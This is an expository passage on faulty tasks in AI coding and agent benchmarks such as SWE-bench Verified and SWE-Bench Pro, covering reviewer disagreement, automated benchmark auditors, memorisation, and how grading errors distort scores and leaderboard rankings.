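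**A majority vote** is cheaper and reduces the effect of individual mistakes. If three experts are each right 90% of the time and make independent errors, their majority is right 97% of the time. But this calculation assumes there is a right answer. If 60% of a profession would pass a piece of work and 40% would fail it, a random panel of three would fail it about 35% of the time, so the verdict would depend heavily on who was on the panel. A vote also needs at least three people, and 94.1% of HealthBench's cases had only two.

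**Reporting the spread of expert verdicts** preserves the disagreement. An agent could receive two thirds of a point when two of three experts pass its work, or the benchmark could report separate scores for agreed and disputed items. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* favours keeping all the verdicts because, with a single correct answer, agreeing with a minority of physicians looks the same as being wrong.

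However, a spread of expert judgements doesn't give a pass or a fail, which users of a benchmark may need. Estimating the spread well also takes many experts. If two of three experts pass a piece of work, the share of the profession that would pass it could be from 9% to 99%, using an exact 95% confidence interval.

**Dropping the item** makes the remaining verdicts more consistent, and is clearly right for items that don't apply. In BIABench, the biologist skipped 13 of the 105 items in at least half of the runs in which they appeared. One of these was whether the agent had respected the user's choice of tools, which was included even in tasks where the user hadn't specified any. Pan and colleagues suggest removing such items from the tasks they don't fit.

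Dropping items only because experts disagree about them is riskier. In the sales example, the criterion on recommendations would probably be dropped first and the one on matching the sales file last. After a few rounds, the rubric might be a reliable test of arithmetic that ignores whether the advice was good.

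## What audits of published benchmarks found

Each SWE-bench task is based on an issue (a bug report or request) from an open-source Python project. SWE-bench Verified leaves out every task to which even one reviewer seriously objected. Engineers working with OpenAI have since reviewed SWE-bench, SWE-bench Verified and the newer SWE-Bench Pro, and each time they found many tasks on which good work could fail. Language models can now audit hundreds of benchmarks in a similar way, but people have to check the models' findings.

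### One objection removes a task

In 2024, 93 Python developers reviewed 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks. For each task, three developers separately gave two labels from 0 to 3, one for how clear the issue was and one for whether the tests would accept valid solutions. A label of 2 or 3 meant the fault was severe enough to discard the task. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the developers first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI engineers had labelled, but they weren't necessarily experts in the projects they reviewed.

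A task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, shows the kind of fault the auditors were looking for. A user had noticed that a function ignored one of its settings and asked whether they were missing something. The test passes only a patch that displays a particular two-sentence warning, but the maintainers settled its wording in a discussion the agent can't see.

OpenAI counted only the most severe of each task's three labels. By this rule, 38.3% of the tasks had an underspecified issue and 61.1% had tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks for these and other problems. It chose 500 of the roughly 539 remaining tasks for SWE-bench Verified.

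The two percentages add up to 99.4%, but only 68.3% of the tasks were removed, so at least 31.1% of the tasks had both faults. That means at least four in five of the tasks with an underspecified issue also had unfair tests. The overlap is unsurprising, because a test for a detail the issue leaves out can count as a fault in the test or in the issue.

Counting the most severe label catches more faults than a majority vote, but it also removes many more sound tasks. Suppose each reviewer wrongly flags 10% of sound tasks and correctly flags 60% of faulty ones, and that their mistakes are independent:

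| Rule for removing a task | Sound tasks removed | Faulty tasks removed |
|---|---|---|
| At least one reviewer flags it | 27% | 94% |
| At least two flag it | 3% | 65% |
| All three flag it | 0.1% | 22% |

OpenAI acknowledges that its filter was probably overzealous. When there are plenty of candidate tasks, it is reasonable to lose a quarter of the sound ones in order to remove nearly all the faulty ones. But because the filter also removed sound tasks, 68.3% is a poor estimate of how much of SWE-bench was broken.

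### How far the three reviewers agreed

OpenAI published the individual labels, and Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2025) used them to calculate Krippendorff's alpha. Their paper, *SPICE*, reports 0.41 for test fairness and 0.24 for issue clarity (0.21 elsewhere in the paper). Both are well below Krippendorff's lower limit of 0.67.

These values also make it possible to estimate how much the most-severe-label rule raised the totals. Let *F* be the share of tasks that at least one reviewer flagged, *c* the share that all three flagged, and *p* the average share that one reviewer flagged. Whenever the reviewers split, two of the three pairs disagree, so

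α = 1 − (2/3)(*F* − *c*) / (2*p*(1 − *p*))

For a given *F* and α, only a narrow range of values for *p* and *c* is possible:

| Fault | At least one reviewer | Average reviewer | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified issue | 38.3% | 17–21% | at most 6% |
| Unfair tests | 61.1% | 34–46% | 17–21% |

This assumes that Oliva and colleagues first reduced the labels to "severe" and "not severe", as they did with their own data. If so, all three reviewers objected to the tests in only about one task in five. Any two reviewers would still have agreed on 71% to 79% of tasks, but chance alone would produce much of that agreement.

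Low agreement doesn't show which reviewers were right. A reviewer who objected alone may have been too strict or may have been the only one to notice a real fault.

Oliva and colleagues tried the same procedure themselves. Seven software-engineering researchers, each with at least three years of professional experience, labelled 840 tasks from a similar collection called SWE-Gym. Two people labelled each task, and the group met every week to discuss disagreements. Even so, weekly alpha ranged from 0.24 to 0.46 for clarity and from −0.01 to 0.39 for tests. Agreement on the tests was lowest in a week spent on a project they didn't know well.

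They conclude that judging whether an issue is clear or a test is adequate is inherently subjective. Their experience with unfamiliar projects suggests that lack of knowledge was also part of the problem. They built an automated labeller as an alternative, but judged only 60% of its labels for tests correct in a sample they checked.

### The 2026 review of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, the best models were solving about 80% of SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. It selected the 138 tasks that o3, one of its own models, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the results as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of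 tasks:

| Fault | Share of the 138 | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require a particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check behaviour that the issue doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

The second check was essential. If six reviewers each wrongly flag 10% of sound tasks, and their errors are independent, 47% of sound tasks will receive at least one objection. OpenAI doesn't report how many objections the second team rejected, so readers can't easily tell how strict that team was.

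If the verdicts are right, at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks (16.4%) are faulty. The 59.4% fault rate can't be applied to the 362 tasks outside the audit, because OpenAI picked tasks its model often failed. Tests that reject good work should be unusually common among those tasks.

A test that accepts bad work has the opposite fault. It makes a task easier, so it is more likely to be found among the tasks OpenAI left out of its audit. A model that had memorised the engineers' fix could also pass an unfair task every time, which would keep that task out too.

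One of the two faulty tasks that OpenAI describes in detail is pylint-4551, which comes from Pylint, a tool for checking Python code. Pylint includes a program that draws diagrams of the code's structure, and the task is to make those diagrams show variables' declared types. The engineers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests load that function by name. If an agent's patch draws correct diagrams but has no function with that name, the test file stops with an error before checking any of them.

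The other task, sympy-18199, comes from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. One of its functions looks for every *x* such that *x*ⁿ and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. According to the issue, the function misses the solution *x* = 0 when *a* is a multiple of *p*. The engineers fixed this and two other reported problems, and the tests cover all three, but the agent receives only the issue about *x* = 0. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed that bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

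### Why three reviewers had passed these tasks

Under the most-severe-label rule, either task would have been excluded from SWE-bench Verified if any of its three reviewers had given it a severe label. The reviewers' reasons can only be inferred.

According to Oliva and colleagues, reviewers judged the tests with the issue and the gold patch in front of them. Seeing the patch probably made faults in the tests harder to notice. In pylint-4551, `get_annotation` appears in both the patch and the tests, so the tests look like a natural check of the solution. A reviewer has to imagine a good solution without that function to notice that the tests would reject it. Running the tests on a solution written by someone who had seen only the issue would have exposed the fault.

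The sympy fault is easy to miss for a different reason. The issue is clear and the tests reasonably check the engineers' fix, but some of the tests have nothing to do with the issue. This is hard to notice without knowing the library or reading the engineers' original proposal, which lists all three problems.

Chance may also explain much of the 16.4% fault rate that OpenAI later found. If each reviewer has a 50% chance of noticing a fault, all three will miss it one time in eight. If half of the 1,699 tasks were faulty, about 106 faulty tasks would pass the screening, making up about 20% of the 539 tasks that remained. That is close to OpenAI's figure, so the reviewers need not have been unusually careless.

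### SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which also takes its tasks from the history of real software projects but has longer ones. In July, it published an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken.

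Two separate reviews then examined those 286 tasks. In one, AI agents inspected each project, ran its tests and studied models' failures, and a researcher made the final judgement. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task, forming an opinion from the instruction, the tests and the gold patch before they saw the automated analysis.

| Review | Judged broken | Share of the 286 | Share of all 731 |
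|---|---|---|---|
| Agents and a researcher | 200 | 70% | 27.4% |
| Five engineers per task | 249 | 87% | 34.1% |

OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken, and it withdrew its recommendation. It doesn't report how often the five engineers agreed with one another, so readers can't tell how many of the 249 verdicts were close.

The engineers also did not review the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. If 10% of those were also broken, the share of tasks the engineers found broken would rise from 34% to about 40%. Mixing some of those tasks into the review would have shown how many broken tasks the filter missed and how readily the engineers called an ordinary task broken.

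The engineers' descriptions of what was wrong overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases. The boundaries between the categories are not very firm. In February, OpenAI called tests that check behaviour the issue doesn't mention "wide tests", and in July it renamed the category "underspecified prompts". Two reviewers could therefore agree that a task is broken, and even on which detail is missing, while one blames the tests and the other the instruction. For an agent's score, agreement that the task is broken matters more than agreement on the category.

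The reviews differed most on tests that check too little, which can let an incomplete fix pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents and the researcher. Such faults are harder to find by studying failed attempts, because the work that exposes them has passed.

OpenAI also has an interest in these results, because its own models lose marks on tasks that reject good work. That is a good reason for others to repeat the audits, though it doesn't make them wrong, and the faults in the two published examples are easy to verify.

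### Specifying too much

An author could repair the task pylint-4551 by telling the agent to write a function called `get_annotation` in a particular file. The tests would then match the instruction, and experts would agree on the verdicts. But the instruction would give the agent part of the design, and equally good patches would fail for breaking a rule that no Pylint user cares about. The task would be overspecified, meaning that its instruction requires more than the client needs.

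A better repair would have the tests run the program on a piece of code and check whether the diagram shows the right types. The sympy task needs no new tests. Its author could either describe the other two problems in the instruction or remove the tests for them.

SWE-Bench Pro gives each task a list of requirements based on the engineers' patch, so that the tests don't depend on hidden details. Critics say these lists often go far beyond what an agent needs to pass, and include implementation details that no test checks. An agent can ignore those details and pass without meeting the task as stated, and it gets no credit for the extra work of following them.

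This complaint is compatible with OpenAI's finding that many prompts in the same benchmark contain too little information, because a list copied from a patch can include a dozen unnecessary details and still omit the one that a test depends on.

Experts who repair tasks can also add unnecessary requirements. In a question about the evolutionary trees of fungi and animals, experts added that the agent must report the answer as a decimal, not a percentage. But Tu, Wang and colleagues point out in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) that the benchmark's model grader already accepted both. A later grader that enforced the new requirement would fail percentage answers that had been acceptable before.

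### Auditing benchmarks with a model

Reviewing tasks by hand is slow. Oliva and colleagues estimate that the 2024 labelling took about 2,265 hours of engineers' time. Wang and colleagues, whose rule about five competent developers came up earlier, built a system called Auto Benchmark Audit that does similar work for an average of about $0.60 per task. It has two stages:

1. One agent downloads the benchmark and makes an inventory of each task: its instruction, environment, tests and reference solution.
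2. Another agent opens those files, compares them and reports any faults. Each report names the kind of fault (instruction, environment or evaluation), its severity, the files that support it and a suggested repair.

In static mode, the auditor reads only the task's own files. In trajectory mode, it also reads records of agents attempting the task and the resulting test output. On the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues audited in both modes, the auditor in static mode rated as major only about half of the major faults it found in trajectory mode.

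Reading agents' attempts could bias the auditor toward blaming the task whenever an agent failed. Wang and colleagues checked for this and found that, in trajectory mode, the auditor also reported major faults in many tasks that agents had passed. This makes the simplest version of the bias unlikely, though an agent's failure could still influence the auditor in close cases.

In May 2026, Wang and colleagues reported major faults in 8,819 of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, or 25.7%. This widely quoted figure comes from static mode. The rate ranged from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety, and was 14.1% for coding and 20.6% for tool use and other interactive work. The combined rate for these last two fields, 16.7%, is a better guide to agent benchmarks, because many of the 168 benchmarks are sets of questions.

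In some benchmarks, the auditor reported major faults in almost every task, including 115 of 116 in one and 197 of 200 in another. Rates this high suggest that the reports within each benchmark share a single cause, which could be a fault in the benchmark's design or the auditor's misreading of it. If so, they should not be counted as independent findings.

### A check against the maintainers' repairs

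Wang and colleagues tested the auditor against faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had found without seeing the audit. The maintainers had proposed repairs to 22 of the benchmark's 89 tasks. Four of the repairs only adjusted things such as memory limits or reference solutions. Wang and colleagues divided the other 18 into 21 separate faults and compared them with the auditor's reports. They ran the auditor in trajectory mode with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model than the Opus 4.7 used for the 25.7% figure.

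The auditor identified the cause of 14 faults, which gives it a recall (the share of known faults found) of 66.7%. On three others, it came close. The published list shows that it was much better at finding some kinds of fault than others:

| Where the fault was | Faults | Found | Partly found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Tests or other grading | 7 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
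| Environment | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

It missed only one instruction fault, an unstated rule in query-optimize against changing the database. It also missed leftover files that let agents cheat and a grader whose software couldn't load some valid models.

The list of 21 faults slightly inflates the auditor's recall. One of the faults is a test that downloads data from the internet, which the maintainers' proposal did not address, according to a note beside the entry. Without that fault, recall would be 13 of 20, or 65%.

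The auditor made 24 reports about the repaired tasks, and 14 of them matched a repair, so its precision (the share of its reports that are correct) was 58.3%. This is a lower bound, because a report that matches no repair may still describe a real fault. The maintainers later repaired 28 tasks in version 2.1 of the benchmark, six more than the proposal, which supports this interpretation.

Wang and colleagues also reviewed 11 reports about seven tasks outside the proposal and judged eight of the reports correct. One of these tasks requires the agent to fit a curve to peaks in laboratory data but doesn't specify which kind of curve. Including the other reports, at least 22 of 35 (63%) were correct.

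People also checked 56 of the auditor's major static-mode findings, from 12 prominent benchmarks, and judged 73% correct and another 18% partly correct. Of 25 trajectory-mode findings about SWE-bench Verified, 92% were correct. Wang and colleagues don't report how many people judged each finding or how often they agreed, which matters because experts differ on whether a task is faulty.

One task in Toolathlon, a benchmark of tool use, requires the agent to fill a spreadsheet with sources about AI models, preferring official websites to code repositories. The auditor reported that for one model, the grader accepts only a link to a private individual's copy of a repository. The human reviewer did not think this was a fault. Wang and colleagues publish the auditor's argument but not the reviewer's. A second reviewer could well have sided with the auditor.

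The auditor also gave major ratings to both of OpenAI's examples, pylint-4551 and sympy-18199, without searching the web or looking up the original fixes. This confirmation is useful but not entirely independent, because the auditor's usual model, Opus 4.7, came out two months after OpenAI's post and may have been trained on it.

### BenchGuard and the cost of false alarms

Tu and colleagues released a simpler auditor, BenchGuard, in April 2026. It sends a language model a single request containing a task's instruction, reference solution, grading program and environment, and asks the model to look for contradictions among them. BenchGuard also uses ordinary programs to run some additional checks.

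Tu and colleagues first applied it to ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that experts had already reviewed several times. The benchmark's makers confirmed 12 faults. In one task, the instruction named a different data file from the one the reference solution used. In another, the agent had to list drugs by their SMILES codes, which describe chemical structures in text, but the grader checked for the drugs' ordinary names.

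These confirmations show that BenchGuard can find real faults that reviewers missed. They can't show what share of faults it finds, because the list contains only faults discovered during the audit. To measure that share, Tu and colleagues used 50 tasks from BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark. Other experts had independently revised 17 of these tasks. Tu and colleagues divided the revisions into 24 faults, 21 of them in the instructions.

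The best of five models, Claude Opus 4.6, found 13 of the 24 (54.2%). Between them, the five models found 20 (83.3%). Wang and colleagues' own auditor, run on the same tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, found 15. The difference between 13 and 15 is too small to show that one system is better.

The five auditors together found 20, 19 or 17 of the 24 faults, depending on which model matched their reports with the experts' revisions. Tu and colleagues checked the matches behind the count of 20 by hand and found no errors.

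Combining five models has the same drawback as counting the most severe of three labels. Together, the models made 383 reports about 50 tasks. Counting only faults that at least three models found leaves far fewer reports to check, but it identifies only 11 of the 24 faults.

Tu and colleagues sorted the 272 reports that didn't match an expert revision even partly:

| What the report contained | Reports |
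|---|---|
| A complaint about grading, with no demonstrated harm | 112 |
| An objection to a defensible scientific choice | 48 |
| A request for information that the environment already provides | 44 |
| A useful clarification that wouldn't change the verdict | 44 |
| A strong sign of a real contradiction | 24 |

Several models had reported the same problems, so the last 24 reports covered only five tasks. In one task, the reference solution drops two biological samples, but the instruction doesn't include this step. All five models reported this, but the experts who revised the benchmark hadn't marked it as a fault.

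Of the 383 reports, 135 (35%) at least partly matched a revision or gave strong evidence of another fault. That rate is low, but it may be acceptable for a tool that only suggests where to look. The audit of all 50 tasks cost less than $15, and sorting the unmatched reports took less than an hour. Publishing the number of reports as the number of faults would be a serious problem.

### What the 25.7% means

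The same caution applies to the 25.7%. If 73% of major findings are correct, about 18.8% of the audited tasks really have a major fault. Counting partly correct findings as well raises the figure to 23.4%. The check covered only 56 findings, so the 73% has a 95% interval of 60% to 83%. Counting only fully correct findings, that puts the share of tasks with a major fault at roughly 16% to 21%.

These adjustments overcorrect slightly because they apply the precision for individual findings to whole tasks. Tasks with major faults had 1.6 major findings on average, so a task can still have a major fault when one of its findings is a false alarm. A larger uncertainty is that none of the 56 findings came from medical or safety benchmarks, which contain 38% of the tasks with major findings, so the auditor's precision on those benchmarks is unknown.

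Correcting only for false alarms also ignores the faults that the auditor missed. On three coding benchmarks, people found many more:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Major faults, static audit | Major or minor, static audit | Faulty tasks found by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 21 | 57 | 82, among the 138 reviewed |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 85 | 227 | 249, among the 286 reviewed |
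| Terminal-Bench 2 | 89 | 5 | 24 | 18, in the proposed repairs |

Even if all 21 tasks with major findings in SWE-bench Verified were among OpenAI's 82, the static audit would have found only about a quarter of the 82. Some of the gap probably comes from different standards, since Wang and colleagues might call a fault minor that OpenAI called material. But adding the minor findings still doesn't close the gap.

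The share of tasks that really have a major fault is

(share with a major finding × precision) + (share without one × miss rate)

where the miss rate is the share of tasks without a major finding that have a major fault anyway. With a precision of 73%, the total is 18.8% if the miss rate is zero, 26% if it is 10% and 34% if it is 20%. The published 25.7% could therefore be too high, too low or about right. To find out, two experts would need to review a random sample of the tasks without major findings, independently and without knowing what the auditor had reported.

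## What wrong verdicts do to scores and rankings

A faulty task affects a benchmark's scores only when the fault changes a verdict, so the number of faulty tasks doesn't show how far the scores are off. The effect on scores and rankings depends on how much good work the grader fails, how much bad work it passes, and whether it makes these errors at the same rate for every agent.

### From the true rate to the reported score

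Let *t* be the share of trials in which the agent's work meets the task as stated. The grader fails a share *f* of this good work and passes a share *g* of the bad work. The reported pass rate is then

*t*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *t*)*g*

If *f* is 15% and *g* is 5%, four agents would score as follows:

| True rate | Good work that passes | Bad work that passes | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68% | 1% | 69% |
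| 70% | 59.5% | 1.5% | 61% |
| 25% | 21.25% | 3.75% | 25% |
| 10% | 8.5% | 4.5% | 13% |

The gap between the two best agents shrinks from 10 points to 8, because the errors multiply every gap by 1 − *f* − *g*. If each agent attempts its own random sample of tasks, telling the measured scores of 69% and 61% apart takes nearly twice as many tasks as telling the true rates of 80% and 70% apart. The grader also lowers the scores of agents whose true rate is above *g*/(*f* + *g*), here 25%, and raises the scores of agents below it.

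A score can therefore be nearly right even when many verdicts are wrong. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a study of image-recognition benchmarks, correcting the labels raised a model's accuracy only from 64.3% to 65.3%. But it turned 26% of the model's errors into successes and 13% of its successes into errors, so about 18% of the original verdicts had been wrong.

Audits rarely report *f* or *g* directly. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stricter tests for half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, partly by creating plausible but faulty patches and finding tests that would catch them. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the top 30 agents' passing patches. That percentage is a share of passing patches, not of bad ones, so it is not *g*. But *g* can be estimated for the leading agent, whose score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. If the new tests are right, 37.8% of its patches were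 bad. The original tests had passed bad patches amounting to 16.6% of the total, so *g* is 16.6/37.8, or about 44%.

### Why more trials don't help

Suppose an agent does good work in 80% of its trials on each of 100 tasks, but on 15 of the tasks the grader accepts only an interpretation of the task that the agent never chooses. Its expected score is 68%. With one trial per task, the 95% interval runs from about 61% to 75%. With 100 trials per task, the interval narrows to between 67.3% and 68.7%, but its center is still 12 points below the 80% of trials in which the agent does good work.

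Vague tasks also distort measures of consistency. Here are two agents that do sound work in every trial of a set of vague tasks, where the grader accepts one of two reasonable readings:

| How the agent chooses a reading | One trial passes | All three pass | At least one of three passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random in each trial | 50% | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| The same one every time, matching the grader on half of the tasks | 50% | 50% | 50% |

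Anthropic recommends the all-trials measure, pass^*k*, for agents that need to be consistent, such as those that serve customers. The first agent looks far less reliable than the second by that measure. A customer might mind that its interpretation keeps changing, but the grader would record this as failed work. The at-least-one measure, by contrast, barely reflects the first agent's trouble with the tasks.

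### Do broken tasks cap the score?

An agent can score higher than the share of a benchmark's tasks that are not broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken, which would cap scores at about 70% if agents failed every broken task. However, it reports a best score of 80.3%, or about 587 tasks.

The cap would hold only if nobody could pass a broken task. If agents can pass a share *q* of the broken tasks, the highest possible score is

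1 − *b*(1 − *q*)

For a score of 80.3% with *b* at 30%, *q* must be at least 34%. OpenAI's two reviews allow a more detailed calculation:

| | Agents and a researcher | Five engineers per task |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| Highest score if nobody can pass them | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Broken tasks the best model must have passed | at least 56 | at least 105 |
| Tasks whose main fault is tests that check too little | about 30 | about 69 |
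| Highest score if agents can pass those tasks | 76.7% | 75.4% |

Weak tests explain part of the excess, because they let incomplete fixes pass. But even if the best model passed every sound task and every task with weak tests, it must still have passed at least 26 to 36 tasks that the reviewers considered broken in other ways.

A model could pass a task that reviewers called broken if it guesses what the tests require. OpenAI says overly strict tests reject "many" correct submissions, so some can still pass. An agent that copies the naming habits of the surrounding code may happen to choose the function name the tests require. The model may also have seen the original fix during training, or the reviewers may have called some sound tasks broken.

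SWE-bench Verified shows the same pattern. If no agent could pass the 82 tasks that OpenAI judged faulty, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. But Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) report in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* that the top ten agents have together solved 91% of the tasks, so together they must have passed at least about 37 of the 82.

### Remembering what the tests want

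A model that has memorized the original fix has an advantage on an underspecified task, because the fix contains the missing detail. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its reviewers had judged almost impossible.

In one of them, django-14725, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. During the task, the model wrote that this parameter may have been added around version 4.1 or 4.2 of Django, the web framework it was repairing. OpenAI traces this to the release notes for version 4.1. The model passed by using a fact about Django's history that an engineer with only the task description would have had to look up or guess.

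Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 points on a 500-task benchmark. The best published score had risen by only 6 points in the preceding six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. However, OpenAI shows GPT-5.2's reasoning for only one of the 31, and the model may have passed others by guessing correctly.

Memory can also reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose agent A solves 80% of the 418 tasks without a known fault and passes half of the 82 faulty ones by recalling the missing detail. Agent B solves 85% of the 418 but passes none of the 82. A scores 75% overall and B scores 71%, although B is better at the work the benchmark is meant to test.

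OpenAI had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task, to find out which models had seen the tasks. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from some tasks. This makes all three models' scores suspect, but the effect on their ranking depends on how much more one model has memorised than another, which OpenAI doesn't report. OpenAI found fewer and milder cases of memorisation in SWE-Bench Pro, so memorisation may explain less of the 80.3% score there.

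### When errors change the order

If the grader fails the same share *f* of every agent's good work and passes the same share *g* of every agent's bad work, the better agent still has the higher expected score as long as *f* + *g* is less than 1. The expected order can reverse when these error rates differ between agents. Suppose the grader fails 25% of agent A's good work because of how A formats its answers, but only 10% of agent B's, and passes 5% of bad work from both. If A truly succeeds on 80% of tasks and B on 70%, A's expected score is 61% and B's is 64.5%.

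Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found a similar problem on HAL, Princeton's public leaderboard. HAL ran nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks using two scaffolds (the software through which a model uses tools and takes actions). The Tool-Calling scaffold was built for the benchmark, and the Generalist scaffold for any task. Generalist scored 13 points lower than Tool-Calling on the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database.

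τ-bench calculates a result only when a conversation formally ends. Generalist often sent a closing message and stopped without triggering that ending, so the grader never ran and HAL stored a fail. The grader had run on 98% of Tool-Calling's trials but only 51% of Generalist's. Liu replayed the recorded actions and applied τ-bench's own rule to the rest. Generalist's pass rate rose from 30% to 43%, which closed the gap, and 48 of the 351 pairs among 27 runs changed order.

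The regrading made the comparison fairer, but some of the new passes may be wrong too. Most of the gain came from tasks that an agent passes if it leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing would also pass them. On tasks that required a change to the database, Generalist's score rose only from 28% to 33%. HAL's maintainers have confirmed the fault and now describe Generalist's scores as a lower bound.

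That fault was in the software that decides when to grade, but changing the criteria can have a similar effect. One release of τ²-bench substantially changed the criteria for 14 of its 50 airline tasks. When Liu regraded 800 older trials under the new criteria, 77 verdicts changed, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. Changes in models' scores ranged from a 7-point fall to a 2.5-point rise, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking.

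Not every change in ranking is meaningful, though. Under the stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified, the leading agent fell to fifth place. Dong, Zhan and Hu found that the same tests rejected between 10.8% and 23.2% of each agent's passes, a wider spread than chance would produce, and reversed 8 of the 18 pairs of adjacent agents whose scores differed. But deleting the same share of passes at random also reversed about eight pairs. The original order of adjacent agents was mostly noise, since their scores were typically only 0.2 to 0.4 points apart.

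The correction was more informative about larger groups. With the original tests, 23 of the top 30 agents were in a statistically indistinguishable leading group. With the stricter tests, only five were. Nobody has published wrong-fail rates for each agent, so Dong, Zhan and Hu could only simulate their effect.

*SALUS* (2026) proposes a minimum gap for trusting a ranking. It estimates that 37% of the 1,534 development questions in BIRD, a benchmark for translating questions into database queries, are flawed. Two systems would then need to be about 5.09 points apart. That figure matches

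1.645 × 2√(*e*/*N*)

where *e* is the share of flawed tasks and *N* the number of tasks. Applied to SWE-bench Verified, with 82 flawed tasks out of 500, the formula gives about 6 points. This is a cautious threshold, because similar systems tend to gain or lose on the same tasks, but the gaps between leading agents are nowhere near it.

### Removing the flagged tasks

The simplest response to faulty tasks is to leave them out. Wang and colleagues recalculated the published scores without any of the tasks their auditor had reported as faulty after reading agents' attempts. They report that average performance rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.

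These figures are almost certainly percentage points. The chart of average changes uses points, and the top 15 entries on SWE-bench Verified gained between 10.7 and 13.2 points each. As relative increases, those gains would be about 14% or more, which doesn't fit an average of 9.9%.

The rise doesn't prove that the removed tasks were unfair. Removing tasks raises an agent's score whenever the agent does worse on them than on the rest, and agents do worse on hard tasks as well as faulty ones. Some of the removed tasks were probably only harder, because the auditor's minor grade covers gaps that a competent developer can close with deliberate effort. Closing such gaps is part of an engineer's job, so removing these tasks also makes the benchmark easier.

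When Wang and colleagues removed only tasks with major faults, the gains were smaller:

| Top 15 entries | Major and minor faults removed | Only major faults removed |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 10.7 to 13.2 points | 4.1 to 5.3 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 5.7 to 14.8 points | 3.1 to 9.3 points |

The right-hand column is a better estimate of the harm done by faulty tasks, but some of the tasks it includes may be hard without being faulty. Removing equally hard tasks that the auditor had not flagged would show how much of the change comes from difficulty. Repairing the faulty tasks and rerunning the agents would be better still, because the benchmark would keep its hard tasks.

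Rankings also shifted. On SWE-bench Verified, the first three entries kept their places under both filters, while others moved by up to eight places under the broader one. But under that filter, the entries in fourth to fifteenth place all scored between 87.5% and 88.3%, so an eight-place move could reflect a difference of less than one percentage point.

The changes on Terminal-Bench 2 were larger. Codex with GPT-5.5 and ForgeCode with GPT-5.4 started almost level, at 82.2% and 81.8%. Under the broader filter, Codex gained 8.6 points and kept first place, while ForgeCode gained 5.7 and fell four places. ForgeCode must have passed more of the flagged tasks than Codex. It may have been better at inferring what the task authors meant, or it may have had some information about the tests, and the scores can't show which.

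### The CORE-Bench rescoring

Claude Opus 4.5's rise from 42% to 95% on CORE-Bench is a dramatic example of a corrected score, but most of the rise had nothing to do with grading. In *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the HAL team gives the intermediate result. The task counts here follow from the percentages:

| Scaffold | Grading | Score | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
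| CORE-Agent | Original | 42% | 19 of 45 |
| Claude Code | Original | 78% | 35 of 45 |
| Claude Code | Corrected by hand | 95% | 42 of 44 |

Changing the scaffold added about 36 points and correcting the grading added about 18, a third of the total gain. The HAL team removed one task that depended on a dataset no longer online and accepted the agent's answers on eight others. The counts imply only seven extra passes, so one of the eight may already have passed.

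Some of the original fails came from how the benchmark set its tolerances. Its makers ran each task three times and accepted answers within a 95% prediction interval based on those runs. If all three runs gave the same number, the interval had no width, and a tiny rounding difference counted as a failure. Other tasks were vague enough that an answer based on a valid interpretation failed.

The corrected 95% isn't comparable with the other scores on the leaderboard, because the *CORE-Bench Hard* page shows a hand-corrected score only for this entry. The next entry, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the same scaffold, scored 62% under the original grading, so it should be compared with the uncorrected 78%. A correction that focuses on an agent's failures can also only raise its score, because it leaves any wrong passes in place.

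The HAL team adds that these errors were much less apparent when the best agents scored around 20%. The formula for the reported pass rate helps explain why. A grader that fails 15% of good work lowers the score by 3 percentage points for an agent that does good work in 20% of trials, but by 12 points for one that does so in 80%. A benchmark may therefore need its most careful review when agents are close to mastering it.

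### When a wrong fail hides a dangerous capability

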